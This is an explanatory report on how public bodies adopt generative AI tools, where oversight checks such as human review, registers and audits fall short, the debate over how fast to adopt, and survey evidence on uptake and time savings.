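# Generative AI in government: why uptake has been fast and where oversight falls short

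## Generative AI in public bodies and who is meant to check it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code in response to an instruction, or prompt. The most familiar examples are ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within about three years public employees in many countries were using such tools for office work such as writing emails, summarising reports and taking minutes. Some public bodies have since bought or built their own versions, and a few let the public put questions to these tools.

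Governments used other kinds of algorithm long before that, and the most notorious scandals involved those. Predictive systems score or rank people, for instance by how likely their benefit claims are to be fraudulent, and one such system played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful welfare debts, used a simpler method, a fixed formula for averaging income. Generative tools fail in different ways, and a check that works for a score or a formula may not work for a page of prose.

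### Scores and summaries

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) uses it as its example of a system that experts can inspect. The tool is a logistic regression, a formula that weights each fact about a family and combines the results, using weights learned from old child welfare records. Auditors can read the weights to see which facts raise a score. They can also compare scores with later events, for example by checking how many families who scored 18 later came to harm, compared with those who scored 4. This comparison is imperfect because a high score can trigger an investigation, which affects what happens next. Scores can also be accurate on average but unfair to one group.

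A large language model is a generative system that writes text. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of text, and it composes an answer by estimating which words are most likely to come next. The UK government (2025) warns officials in its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* that this method can produce content that looks plausible but is false. Most people call this hallucination, though fabrication is a plainer name.

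Public bodies usually have not built the models they use. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this tempts agencies to rely on the vendor's general test results when they should test the tool on their own task. Their example is New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched to help business owners with local rules. It wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

Testing a summary is harder than testing an answer about tips, where the law supplies the right answer. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a long document has no single correct summary. Two summaries can contain only true sentences and still lead a reader to opposite decisions. To measure how often a summary changes a decision, they had a language model cut 300 quarterly filings from large US companies to short lists of points, each about 4% of the filing's length.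 Other AI models then judged each company's prospects as good, neutral or bad, once from the full text and once from the summary. The judgement changed for 31.5% of the filings. Some of that is noise, since the same models gave a different answer in 7.0% of cases when they read the full text again.

Most of the lost material was caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts, which made up 25% of the facts in the filings and 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers restored these qualifications, 37% of the changed judgements returned to the original, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of other facts. Telling the summarising model to keep qualifications reduced the rate of changed judgements to 21.2%, still three times the noise. The judgements were made by AI models using financial texts, so the percentages should not be applied to a benefits office. Summaries of case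 files probably also change judgements by dropping qualifications, and the effect may be worse there because case files can be very long, and Lee and colleagues found that qualifications survived better in shorter documents.

A summary can mislead by omitting facts, changing the framing or fabricating information. A change of framing keeps the facts but shifts the tone, for example from neutral to negative. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found this in 14.5% to 16% of summaries of interviews and product reviews for most of the models it tested, which were small or are now old, and in 34.5% for one model. Fabrications have already reached official files. The British charity CARE (2026) reports erroneous warnings of suicidal ideation in people's care records.

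### What officials use it for

Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). Among those who used generative AI, more than 70% wrote emails with it and more than half used it to read, review or edit documents. Work directly with the public was the least common use in every profession. US federal agencies' inventories show a similar pattern. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the agencies for Congress, reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that 61% of the 282 generative AI uses that 11 agencies listed for 2024 were for internal support, 15% for services to the public and 9% for health.

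Internal uses can still cause harm, because much internal paperwork is about particular people. The Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration is piloting generative AI to draft caseworkers' letters and summarise regulations. In Britain, 85 local authorities use AI transcription tools in social care to record conversations and turn them into notes, according to Ada Lovelace Institute research that CARE cites. US Citizenship and Immigration Services is developing a system to translate documents.

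Public bodies also commonly use generative AI to search policy. At the European Commission, staff can put questions to tools that retrieve passages from internal collections of legislation and research, then write an answer from them. This reduces the risk of fabrication but does not remove it, since the model still writes the answer. Chatbots for the public often work in much the same way. Italy's social security institute has put generative assistants on its user portal, where pensioners and jobseekers have to spot the mistakes.

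### An invented case

Suppose Anna Berg, 52, receives a disability allowance that is up for renewal. Her file runs to sixty pages. Her doctor has written that she can walk 200 metres on a good day and has one or two good days a week. She missed two assessment appointments in March, and a discharge note forty pages later shows that she was in hospital on both dates. Her sister appears once, as an emergency contact.

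A caseworker with thirty benefit renewals to finish that week asks an AI assistant to summarise a file in half a page. The summary describes a claimant who can walk 200 metres, has repeatedly missed appointments and lives with a sister who does the shopping. The caseworker finds the summary clear and consistent, refuses the renewal and signs the letter.

Formally, a human made that decision. The AI did not recommend an outcome or score anyone. But the caseworker never weighed the good days against the bad ones, because the summary left out the bad ones. Checking the summary line by line against the file would expose the error about the live-in sister. It might well miss the problem with the 200 metres, because that figure is in the file, in the doctor's own words. Unless the agency keeps the summary and labels it, Berg's records may not show that a machine chose the facts the caseworker saw.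 A predictive system would at least have logged a score that her lawyer could request.

### How the tool reached the caseworker's desk

Individual use means a public employee uses an AI tool at work, whoever provides it. Organisational adoption means the public body has formally approved, bought or deployed a tool. Unapproved use, often called shadow AI, is individual use of tools the employer has not approved. The caseworker in Berg's case might be using an assistant the agency bought or a personal ChatGPT account, and the summary could be identical either way.

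In the EU countries that Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, 65% of respondents had used generative AI at work, while 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The respondents came from an online panel whose members may well be keener on technology than most public servants, so the 65% figure is probably too high. The gap between the two figures does not measure unapproved use, because some employers tolerate tools they have never formally adopted, and staff whose employer has bought one tool may prefer another.

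*The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) documents that preference in 31 interviews across eight administrations, where officials described choosing between a secure internal tool with fewer functions and a commercial one that did more. In KPMG's survey *Half of public servants turn to AI raising risks* (2025), half of the Canadian public servants who used AI at work relied on publicly available tools. In a Thomson Reuters survey, about 27% of government professionals admitted using tools their organisation had not approved, and people tend to under-report breaking their employer's rules.

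Unapproved use is hard to oversee because most formal checks begin when an organisation buys a tool, proposes a project or launches a system. An employee who opens a browser tab triggers none of these checks. Boucher, Tangi and colleagues write in *GenAI in the shadows* that this sort of adoption can bypass the organisation itself. That leaves instructions to staff, such as the UK government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, which tells them never to put sensitive or personal data into public tools because government has no oversight of what happens to the data afterwards. The caseworker who pasted Berg's file into a personal account broke that rule, probably without anyone noticing.

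### The chain of checks

Five checks are meant to keep a faulty summary from causing Berg lasting harm: first the official, then the agency's approval process, public disclosure, outside auditors and inspectors, and finally the courts.

The first check is human review, in which an official checks the AI's output before anyone acts on it. The UK's playbook requires people to validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. Fully validating a summary, though, means reading the original document, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Officials are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They are still responsible for the result. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that social workers take full responsibility for AI transcription tools, while their views of how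 reliable the tools are vary widely. Guidance might make those views more consistent, but it often does not reach staff. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, only 8% of UK respondents had heard of the government's Generative AI Framework, which was then just over a year old.

The next check is the agency's own approval process. Since 2019, Canada has required federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the country's AI register. An impact assessment is a structured review of a system's likely effects on people, and agencies should do it before deployment. US federal agencies must complete one for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Each agency's chief AI officer tracks these systems and can waive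 particular requirements in writing. It is arguable whether the half-page summary was a "principal basis" for refusing Berg, and the agency itself decides whether it was.

Approval also tends to happen once. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials, who described data protection and security units that can veto projects but get involved only when triggered by events such as a new project or a new kind of data. After approval, oversight largely stopped. This suits software that stays the same, but a vendor can replace the model inside an approved assistant without the agency's staff seeing any change.

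Disclosure lets people outside the agency know that a system exists. One form is the algorithm register, a public list in which government bodies describe the algorithms and AI they use. The UK requires central departments to publish records of algorithmic tools they use in decision-making, and US agencies must post annual inventories of their AI uses, although the Defense Department is exempt. Register entries describe tools rather than individual cases, so Berg could learn from one that the agency has a summariser, but not that it had summarised her case.

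Outside auditors and inspectors can demand more information than an agency chooses to publish. They include GAO, bodies that supervise a single service such as social work or policing, and bodies that enforce data protection law. They often still start from the agency's own records. GAO counted generative uses from agencies' inventories and asked each agency to confirm the count. When the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer in time, GAO relied on its own interpretation of the inventory. Generative tools are also harder to audit because a thorough audit needs access to the underlying model, which belongs to a company.

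Courts and tribunals are the last check, and they can overturn a decision. But they act only when somebody brings a case, which takes time, money and a reason to suspect a mistake. A tribunal that read Berg's whole file would probably find the hospital note and restore her allowance. But it might never learn why the caseworker had missed the note, and the assistant would still be used to summarise other people's files.

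These checks also differ in legal force. The first global study of algorithmic accountability policies in the public sector, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Open Government Partnership, found policies ranging from binding commitments to voluntary guidelines.

### Oversight gaps, and four tests for a check

An oversight gap is a use of AI that affects the public and is either not checked or checked only on paper. For example, a caseworker may use a personal account that was never approved and appears in no register, or an official may tick a box to confirm a review after only reading the AI-generated summary. The second kind of gap is harder to find because the paperwork looks complete. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), governments increasingly treat AI as something to regulate in the market rather than something to account for in their own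 use of power.

Four questions help to tell a working check from a nominal one.

1. Does it cover the systems in use? A register of purchased tools leaves out whatever staff open on their own accounts.
2. Is what it records true? GAO found quality problems in the data that agencies had entered in their AI inventories. An official's signature under a summary is also a record, and it can be false.
3. Does anyone use it? An impact assessment can be accurate and sit unread, and a register helps nobody if claimants, lawyers and journalists never open it.
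4. Has it changed or stopped a deployment?

The question about deployments is the most informative and the easiest to misjudge. Some officials interviewed by Schmitz and colleagues said they cut back their projects before showing them to the compliance units. In such cases the files contain no refusal, even though the check changed what the agency built. The absence of refusals therefore shows little about whether oversight had an effect, and the people who ran the projects are often better sources than the files.

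## Three views on how fast governments should adopt generative AI

People who agree that generative AI should be checked disagree about how much checking should come before a public body starts using it. Many ministers and technology officials want to adopt it quickly and rely on staff to catch mistakes. Others, including researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, want better evidence and safeguards first. Several civil liberties groups want to keep the technology out of some decisions, such as those on asylum claims.

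### Adopt quickly and rely on officials to check

Advocates of fast adoption start with the harm that slow services already do. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said sluggish public sector technology was "costing us all a fortune in time and money", as quoted in the University of Cambridge's *AI can unlock productivity in public services* (2025). The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, made the same argument about asylum, promising in a press release reproduced by the Electronic Immigration Network that AI would help to stop claimants "being stuck in limbo at the taxpayers' expense".

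These harms are easy to overlook. A claimant who is wrongly refused can appeal, and a tribunal or a journalist may hear about it. Someone who waits an extra eight months for a correct decision is also harmed, but nobody records that a tool could have shortened the wait, and nobody has to answer for leaving it unused.

The technology investor Matt Clifford, who wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), called investing in AI an "asymmetric bet", because the risks of doing too little "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite". For government's own use, he proposed a "Scan > Pilot > Scale" approach, in which departments would look for useful tools, run trials through light-touch procurement and expand the ones that worked, adding controls as spending grew.

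Clifford's bet was mainly about the country's computing power, talent and companies, so it does not fully apply to casework. A country that invests too much in AI mostly wastes its own money, but if a benefits office rushes a tool into use, the errors may harm claimants. Tying controls to spending has a related weakness, since a cheap summariser can affect as many people as an expensive one.

In the United States, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" when the White House (2025) announced new rules for federal agencies. The main one, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), was a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, numbered M-25-21. It told agencies to "lean forward" and to let officials throughout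 the agency accept risk on its behalf. It also kept minimum safeguards for high-impact AI and told agencies to stop using any such system whose risks they could not mitigate, though they can do so only if someone notices the system's errors.

Defenders of particular tools say that an official still reads the output. The Home Office has given asylum caseworkers one AI tool that summarises interviews and another that searches country policy. Alex Norris (2026), then a Home Office minister, told Parliament in March that caseworkers in the trials reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster with the summary tool and saved 37 minutes of research per case with the search tool. In April he added that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. American police have made a similar defence of Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-camera audio. A deputy police chief in Fresno,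 California, whose department was trying it on minor offences, called it "nothing more than a template", according to Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports*.

### Put safeguards first

People who want safeguards first generally accept that governments will use AI, but they doubt that governments know enough to judge the benefits of adopting it quickly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, made part of this case in a May 2026 briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies, *Measuring up: Evaluating claims about AI and productivity in the UK public sector*. UK government estimates of the possible savings and productivity benefits run as high as £45 billion a year, and informed a promise of much higher spending on digital technology and AI.

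Deshmukh and Davies found weak methods behind many such figures. Imogen Parker (2026), in an article also titled *Measuring up*, gives examples from the institute's research. Some researchers ask staff how much time AI has saved them but don't let them answer that a task took longer. Others break jobs into tasks and ask an AI model which of them AI could do. Few count the technology's lifetime cost or return after a pilot to see whether the gains lasted. The briefing, quoted by Markson (2026) in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, warns that one estimate can help to "lock in technology choices for years to come".

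The briefing is about productivity, and Deshmukh and Davies did not test whether human review or public registers work. It is relevant here because the case for speed depends on large benefits. If nobody has measured those benefits properly, a minister who says that delay does more harm than error is guessing about the harm of delay. But a badly measured saving may still be real.

The institute's own research gives some grounds for optimism. Social workers told its researchers that transcription tools could improve the speed and quality of their work. But some managers implied that they might use the time saved to give each social worker more cases, so the tools could improve the service or wear out the staff. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings* reports that the institute wants public bodies to track error rates, service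 quality and staff well-being from the start of a deployment to find out which happens.

Better measurement might even speed up adoption. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, found that 35 of the 36 members it surveyed used AI in at least one area of government. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) links the difficulty of measuring AI's impact to a proliferation of pilots "with little potential to scale". Unlike Barbaccia, the OECD thinks projects stall because nobody can show that they work.

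Clear rules may also help. Castro (2026), in *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI*, reports a Google-sponsored survey for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours adoption. In countries with clear guidance and backing for AI use, 91% of public servants felt confident using it, far more than elsewhere. Confident staff are not necessarily more accurate, and they may check AI output less. But the survey weakens the idea that rules mainly slow people down. The effect of rules probably depends largely on whether staff can follow them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that US agencies could struggle to work out when in a purchase to assess a tool's risks, because AI guidance came on top of existing procurement rules.

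### Keep it out of decisions on liberty, asylum or subsistence

The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, is asking the public to support its campaign *Ban AI tools in asylum decision making*. It argues that the Home Office uses AI to summarise interviews in which people explain why they fled, but does not tell them, so they cannot check what the summary left out or changed. According to a legal opinion that the group commissioned, reported by EIN, the tools "create new text" for the caseworker rather than only index the evidence. In a June 2026 briefing, the group argued that a human signature does not solve this, because the caseworker's view of the claim may already rest on the AI's text.

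Draft One, made by the US company Axon, drafts police reports by transcribing the audio from an officer's body camera and using a language model to write it up in the first person. The officer edits the draft and swears that it is true. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Jay Stanley (2024) argues that this can damage evidence even when the draft is accurate. Normally a court has the recording and the officer's separate memory of events. If the officer starts from an AI draft, the court instead has the recording and a retelling of it, and the draft may alter what the officer remembers. Stanley also argues that having to write down the reasons for a search reminds officers of the limits on their power.

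Defendants may be unable to find out what the AI contributed. An Axon executive told prosecutors that the company does not store the original draft, "and that's by design", to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for its customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 and concluded that even a police chief has "no meaningful way to audit" its use.

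The same reasoning extends to money that people live on, such as the disability allowance in Anna Berg's invented case.

Many of those who object would accept something short of a permanent ban. In its October 2026 report *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the Open Rights Group asks the Home Office to suspend the tools, commission an independent audit and publish the findings. Stanley suggests that officers could dictate their own accounts for software to transcribe and tidy up, with the audio kept. According to EFF, prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse police narratives written with AI "for now" and hope reliable tools will arrive soon.

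More than 140 organisations asked the US government to stop using AI in immigration decisions. EFF, which supported the request, wrote that algorithms should never get "the final say" on whether someone deserves a safe haven. The Home Office could reply that it already meets that standard, because a caseworker decides every claim. But meeting it would not address the Open Rights Group's objection, which is to AI writing what the caseworker reads before deciding.

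The case for excluding AI is weakest when it leaves out how people work without it. Tired caseworkers skim long transcripts, and officers omit things from reports they write themselves. Excluding AI protects people only if the human-written version is more accurate or easier to challenge.

### What drives uptake

Supporters of fast adoption tend to assume that public servants turn to AI because they have too much work. If they are right, uptake should be highest where queues are longest, and slow approval should push staff towards unapproved tools. Esnaashari and colleagues found a gap in EU countries between individual use and organisational adoption, which fits this explanation but could also arise because staff are curious about the tools.

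The argument that queues justify fast adoption would be much weaker if political mandates and cheap vendor offers explained most organisational adoption, because ministers and vendors would then be deciding where the tools went. If workload were shown to explain uptake, the other two views would be harder to defend. People who want safeguards first would need an approval process quick enough that staff didn't open an unapproved tool in their browser instead, and supporters of a ban would have to show that overworked staff would obey it.

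### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Norris says caseworkers must read all the evidence, but also that the trial group got through transcripts 32% faster, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Summaries may help caseworkers read the full transcript faster, or caseworkers may be reading less of it. The timing data are not enough to determine which. The Open Rights Group adds that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to check AI output against the original source.

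A better test would plant known errors and omissions in summaries during ordinary work, count how many the caseworkers caught, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who had only the transcript. Axon offers a crude version of this in Draft One, which police departments can set to insert absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, to make sure that officers read the draft. Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies did not want the feature. It also doesn't test whether officers notice omissions, which are harder to spot than absurd sentences.

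If reviewers catch most errors under normal caseloads, that would answer much of the Open Rights Group's objection to human review, though claimants would still have a case for being told. It would do less to answer Stanley's argument about memory and evidence. Low catch rates would remove the main safeguard for fast adoption and weaken any safeguards-first plan that includes human review. The Home Office has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Catch rates would be more useful in those evaluations than more figures on minutes saved.

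### Whether disclosure and assessment change conduct

The safeguards-first position depends on this question more than the others do. In the asylum dispute, officials completed equality and data protection assessments before the pilots, according to a ministerial answer republished on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament. The Open Rights Group replies that the Home Office has released its data protection assessments only in redacted form and has not put the tools on the public register. Both accounts can be true. An unpublished assessment may make a department think harder, but outsiders cannot examine its contents and raise objections.

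The useful evidence would be cases in which an assessment or a register entry led an agency to change, delay or drop a tool, including the quiet changes that officials make before they submit a project. If there are many, supporters of speed should accept that some of what they call bottlenecks prevents harm. If there are almost none, supporters of the middle position would have to find checks that work better, or else support fast adoption for minor uses and exclusion for serious ones.

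### Who bears the cost of delay or error

Delay harms everyone in a queue a little, while a bad AI summary can seriously harm a few people who may never learn the cause. The Labour MP Bell Ribeiro-Addy, quoted by the Open Rights Group, complained that the Home Office had not justified why people "with the least power, should bear the greatest risks". Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, told the group that a quicker decision is not an improvement if it is wrong.

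A wrong decision can also make the queue longer, because some people appeal. The Home Office's trial figures add up to about an hour saved per case. Suppose that an appeal takes 30 hours of officials', lawyers' and judges' time, a figure invented for illustration. One extra appeal in every 30 cases would then cancel out the time saved, even without counting the harm to the person refused. The bigger unknown is how many wrong decisions the tools cause or prevent.

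An error rate above that break-even point would undermine the case for fast adoption by its own standard. If the tools prevented more errors than they caused, a ban would harm claimants, and its supporters would have to rely on people's right to know how officials reached a decision and to contest it. Clear evidence that the tools shortened waits would put pressure on the safeguards-first camp to set a deadline for its checks. Stanley cites a randomised trial in one police department in which officers using AI wrote their reports no faster than officers without it. That was a single trial of an early product, but if the result held elsewhere, police forces would have no saved time to weigh against the errors.

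## How fast uptake has been, and whether workload explains it

Public employees' use of AI has grown quickly. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, by Makridis, reports Gallup polling from the United States. The share of public employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 17% in spring 2023 to 28% a year later, and reached 43% by the last quarter of 2025. It is harder to establish whether government has moved faster than other employers, and the answer depends on the comparison used.

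### Government and private firms

Gallup asked private-sector employees the same question, and 41% used AI, two points fewer than in government. But private employees used it more often, with 25% using it at least a few times a week, compared with 21% of public employees. Government's lead came entirely from occasional users, who made up 22% of its staff and 16% of private employees. The 43% figure for government counts someone who used AI a few times last year the same as someone who uses it all day.

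Government also employs more people at desks, where AI is most useful, so its AI use ought to be well ahead of the private sector's. Makridis acknowledges that this difference makes the public sector look better in the comparison. In Gallup's breakdown by industry, 77% of technology employees used AI, as did 64% in finance and 62% in professional services. Government and public policy was at around 41% to 43%, level with healthcare and manufacturing. Schools, many of them public, were at 56% and probably raise the public-sector total. A tax official's closest private equivalents work in finance or professional services, where use was about 20 points higher than in government.

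Makridis still finds the growth notable, because federal agencies worked under stricter AI rules until recently and the public sector had long lagged. On that reading, government has caught up with the private average but has not overtaken private offices.

Gallup's newer results do not show whether the two-point lead lasted, because they give no total for the public sector. *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's page of running results, puts AI use among all US employees at 53% in August 2026, with 32% using it at least a few times a week. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries, including government.

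Comparing employers is harder than comparing employees. In Gallup's late 2025 data, 37% of public employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, against 53% of private employees, which puts government clearly behind. Two separate surveys show a larger gap, but it means less because one asked executives and the other asked employees. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were actively using AI. Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed public employees, and 36% in the UK and 32% in the US said their organisation had adopted it. An executive who knows of one department's licences can answer yes for the whole firm, whereas a nurse may not know what the hospital has bought.

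### Surveys that vendors paid for

Companies that sell AI to governments have sponsored surveys with much more flattering results. Route Fifty's *Most government leaders say they outpace private sector on AI adoption* reports research by the analyst firm IDC for Salesforce, which sells AI agents (software that can carry out tasks with little supervision). In that research, 82% of government organisations had adopted agents, and 60% of their leaders believed they were ahead of the private sector in adopting them.

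The 60% figure reflects these leaders' opinions of firms they do not run. The 82% figure depends on what respondents meant by "adopted". A leader with one pilot running could reasonably have given the same answer as one whose whole agency relied on agents. The 82% is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, found that nearly 60% of the federal AI uses for which agencies reported a stage were still pilots or had not reached deployment.

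Google has sponsored two more surveys. Kelly (2026), in *New Google Public Sector research*, describes a survey of 250 federal IT leaders and influencers. Its headline is that almost nine in ten agencies use AI, but the respondents were individuals, several of whom may work for the same department, and IT leaders are the staff most likely to know of an AI project in their agency. The Center for Data Innovation's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index* (2026) is broader, covering 3,335 public servants in 10 countries. It includes no private employees, so it can't show that government is ahead of the private sector.

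The claims that government has adopted generative AI faster than private firms may have some basis. James McClain, a technology official at the US National Institutes of Health, told Route Fifty that agencies have many tasks in common and can share what works, while private firms have "a million different things they have to deliver on". This might help government adopt faster in future, but showing that it already has would require evidence gathered in the same way from both sectors.

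### How many staff use generative AI

The best recent figures from outside the United States come from Esnaashari and colleagues, published in November 2026 but dating from March 2025. They found that 55% of UK public sector workers had used generative AI, up from 22% in their 2023 survey. Part of that rise may come from a difference in the question, because the 55% includes people who had tried the tools and given up, while the 22% seems to describe people who were using them at the time. Across all regions and all kinds of AI, 63% of respondents were current users and another 11% had stopped.

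The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and did not weight the answers to match the public workforce. They ran the survey only in English, so Polish or Italian officials had to be comfortable answering in a second language. Of the 568 respondents from the seven EU countries, 41% worked in education and 41% were under 30. Both groups use AI more than average. The gap between the 65% of EU respondents who used generative AI and the 19% whose organisation had adopted AI is therefore probably real, but it partly reflects the large shares of young people and education workers in the sample.

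Estimates of AI use among US public employees depend heavily on who answers. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 70% had used generative AI. Nine months later, Gallup found in a random sample that 43% used any AI at least a few times a year. InnovateUS, which trains public employees, collected more than 106,000 responses from people about to start its courses. Just over half of them had never used generative AI (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*).

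People who sign up for training are more likely to be beginners, and people who take paid online surveys are more likely to be comfortable with new software. Gallup's survey avoids both problems, so its 43% is the most reliable of the three figures. Part of the gap between the 43% and the 70% comes from how each survey defines use, since someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2024 counts toward the 70% but not the 43%.

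### Counting projects

Project counts avoid the question of who answers a survey, but changes in reporting can skew them. GAO reviewed the AI inventories of 11 federal agencies and found 32 generative uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Some of that nearly ninefold rise came from better reporting. Federal officials issued more detailed instructions for the 2024 inventories, and agencies that had previously listed no generative uses began to list them. Four of the 11 had reported none in 2023.

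Reporting rules can also lower a count. Officials at the Department of Energy and NASA told GAO that their totals for all AI fell because the new instructions clarified what counted as research. Brookings found that 21 agencies filed inventories in 2023 and 41 in 2025, when the total number of reported AI uses passed 3,600. It attributed part of the growth to clearer guidance.

Most of the increase in GAO's count of generative AI uses is probably real growth rather than better reporting. Better reporting should also have raised the count of other AI uses, which rose by about half, from 539 to 828. If generative uses had risen in the same proportion, there would have been about 49 in 2024. This check is rough, though, and agencies may have described their projects more fully in 2024, which would have made the generative ones easier to spot.

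Most of the growth was in planned uses. Of the 282 uses, 84 had got no further than a documented need, and agencies were still buying or building another 75. The other 123 were in testing, in operation or already retired. The total also doesn't reflect scale, because a trial with five analysts counts the same as an assistant for an entire department.

### Do the busiest staff use it most?

Advocates of fast adoption usually attribute the rapid uptake to workload, and staff are certainly under pressure. UK public service productivity grew by only 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, and even after a better year in 2023 it was about 4% below its pre-pandemic level, according to official statistics cited by Esnaashari and colleagues. In the United States, *Federal worker engagement dropped sharply after 2025 reforms, Gallup finds* (2026) describes rising burnout among federal employees during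 the 2025 workforce cuts, and a steeper fall in engagement than among comparable public employees.

Staff use the tools mostly for paperwork, which also fits the workload explanation. Even in social welfare and housing, where few staff use generative AI, those who do often use it for meeting minutes.

The most overstretched services have taken up AI the least, which is the opposite of what we would expect if workload decided uptake. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 49% of staff in social welfare and housing and 53% in public safety and security had used generative AI, compared with 88% in technology and digital services and 79% in education. The 2023 survey found the same pattern, with use at 11% in social care and 12% in the emergency services.

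This is a crude test, because teachers can be as overworked as social workers. A better one would check whether the busiest staff in each profession used AI the most. The questionnaire asked people how many hours they worked and how much of their time went on administration, but the published paper does not compare those answers with AI use.

Low use in welfare and policing may also have causes that are consistent with the workload explanation. These jobs involve confidential files and a lot of time away from a desk. GAO asked 12 agencies about their policies, and all of them, including several that handle sensitive records, limit generative AI in some way. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, forbids staff to put its sensitive data into public tools. Nearly 70% of the social welfare staff in the international survey worried about bias in AI, compared with half of those in technology.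 An overloaded caseworker might badly want an AI tool but have no permitted way to use one.

If so, use in social welfare should be higher where employers have provided AI tools. The regional figures suggest that it is, though they cover any kind of AI, not only generative tools.

| Share of respondents | UK | EU | South Africa | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare and housing: staff who had used AI | 54% | 40% | 86% | 45% |
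| Social welfare and housing: staff who said their organisation had adopted it | 43% | 10% | 64% | 20% |
| Education: staff who had used AI | 70% | 86% | 94% | 83% |
| Education: staff who said their organisation had adopted it | 27% | 22% | 49% | 32% |

In social welfare, regions rank in the same order for staff use of AI as for adoption by employers. This isn't true in education, where EU teachers had the second-highest use despite the lowest employer adoption. Teachers seem to start using AI without waiting for their employers to adopt it, while social workers mostly wait. But only 188 of the 3,362 respondents worked in social welfare and housing, including roughly two dozen in the EU and fewer than twenty in South Africa. The pattern also doesn't hold for public safety staff, so it needs testing in a larger survey.

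Staff cuts are ambiguous evidence for the workload explanation. They leave more work for the remaining staff, which should make a time-saving tool attractive. But Brookings suggests that the US administration may have made federal employees more hesitant to adopt AI by openly linking it to workforce cuts. Few people will volunteer to show that software can do part of their work when colleagues are losing their jobs.

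### How much time it saves

The workload explanation also depends on AI saving busy people time. The largest government trial ran in Britain in the last three months of 2024, when 12 organisations gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Microsoft has since advertised the result as "less time on admin, more time delivering what matters".

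Those minutes were self-reported rather than timed. In a survey near the end of the trial, 7,115 people picked a range for their daily time saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators averaged the midpoints of the ranges, counting the top one as 60 minutes. More than a third of respondents reported saving over half an hour a day, and 17% noticed no clear saving.

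Survey respondents were also keener on Copilot than licence holders as a whole. In a typical month about one licence holder in five did not use Copilot, but only 2% of respondents said they had never used it. If everyone who skipped the survey saved nothing, the average saving would drop to about nine minutes a day. Even under this assumption, the most pessimistic possible, the saving would be worth having if respondents estimated their own savings correctly.

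One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, looked more closely. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For one week, participants recorded each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken otherwise. Unusually, the evaluators counted the time as lost if somebody threw the output away or did the task only because Copilot was there.

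With that adjustment, most kinds of task still showed small time savings, with the largest in written work. Scheduling and image creation took longer with Copilot. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that slides took over seven minutes less to make on average, but were of lower quality and needed correcting. Users in the cross-government survey had reported that Copilot saved them 19 minutes on presentations.

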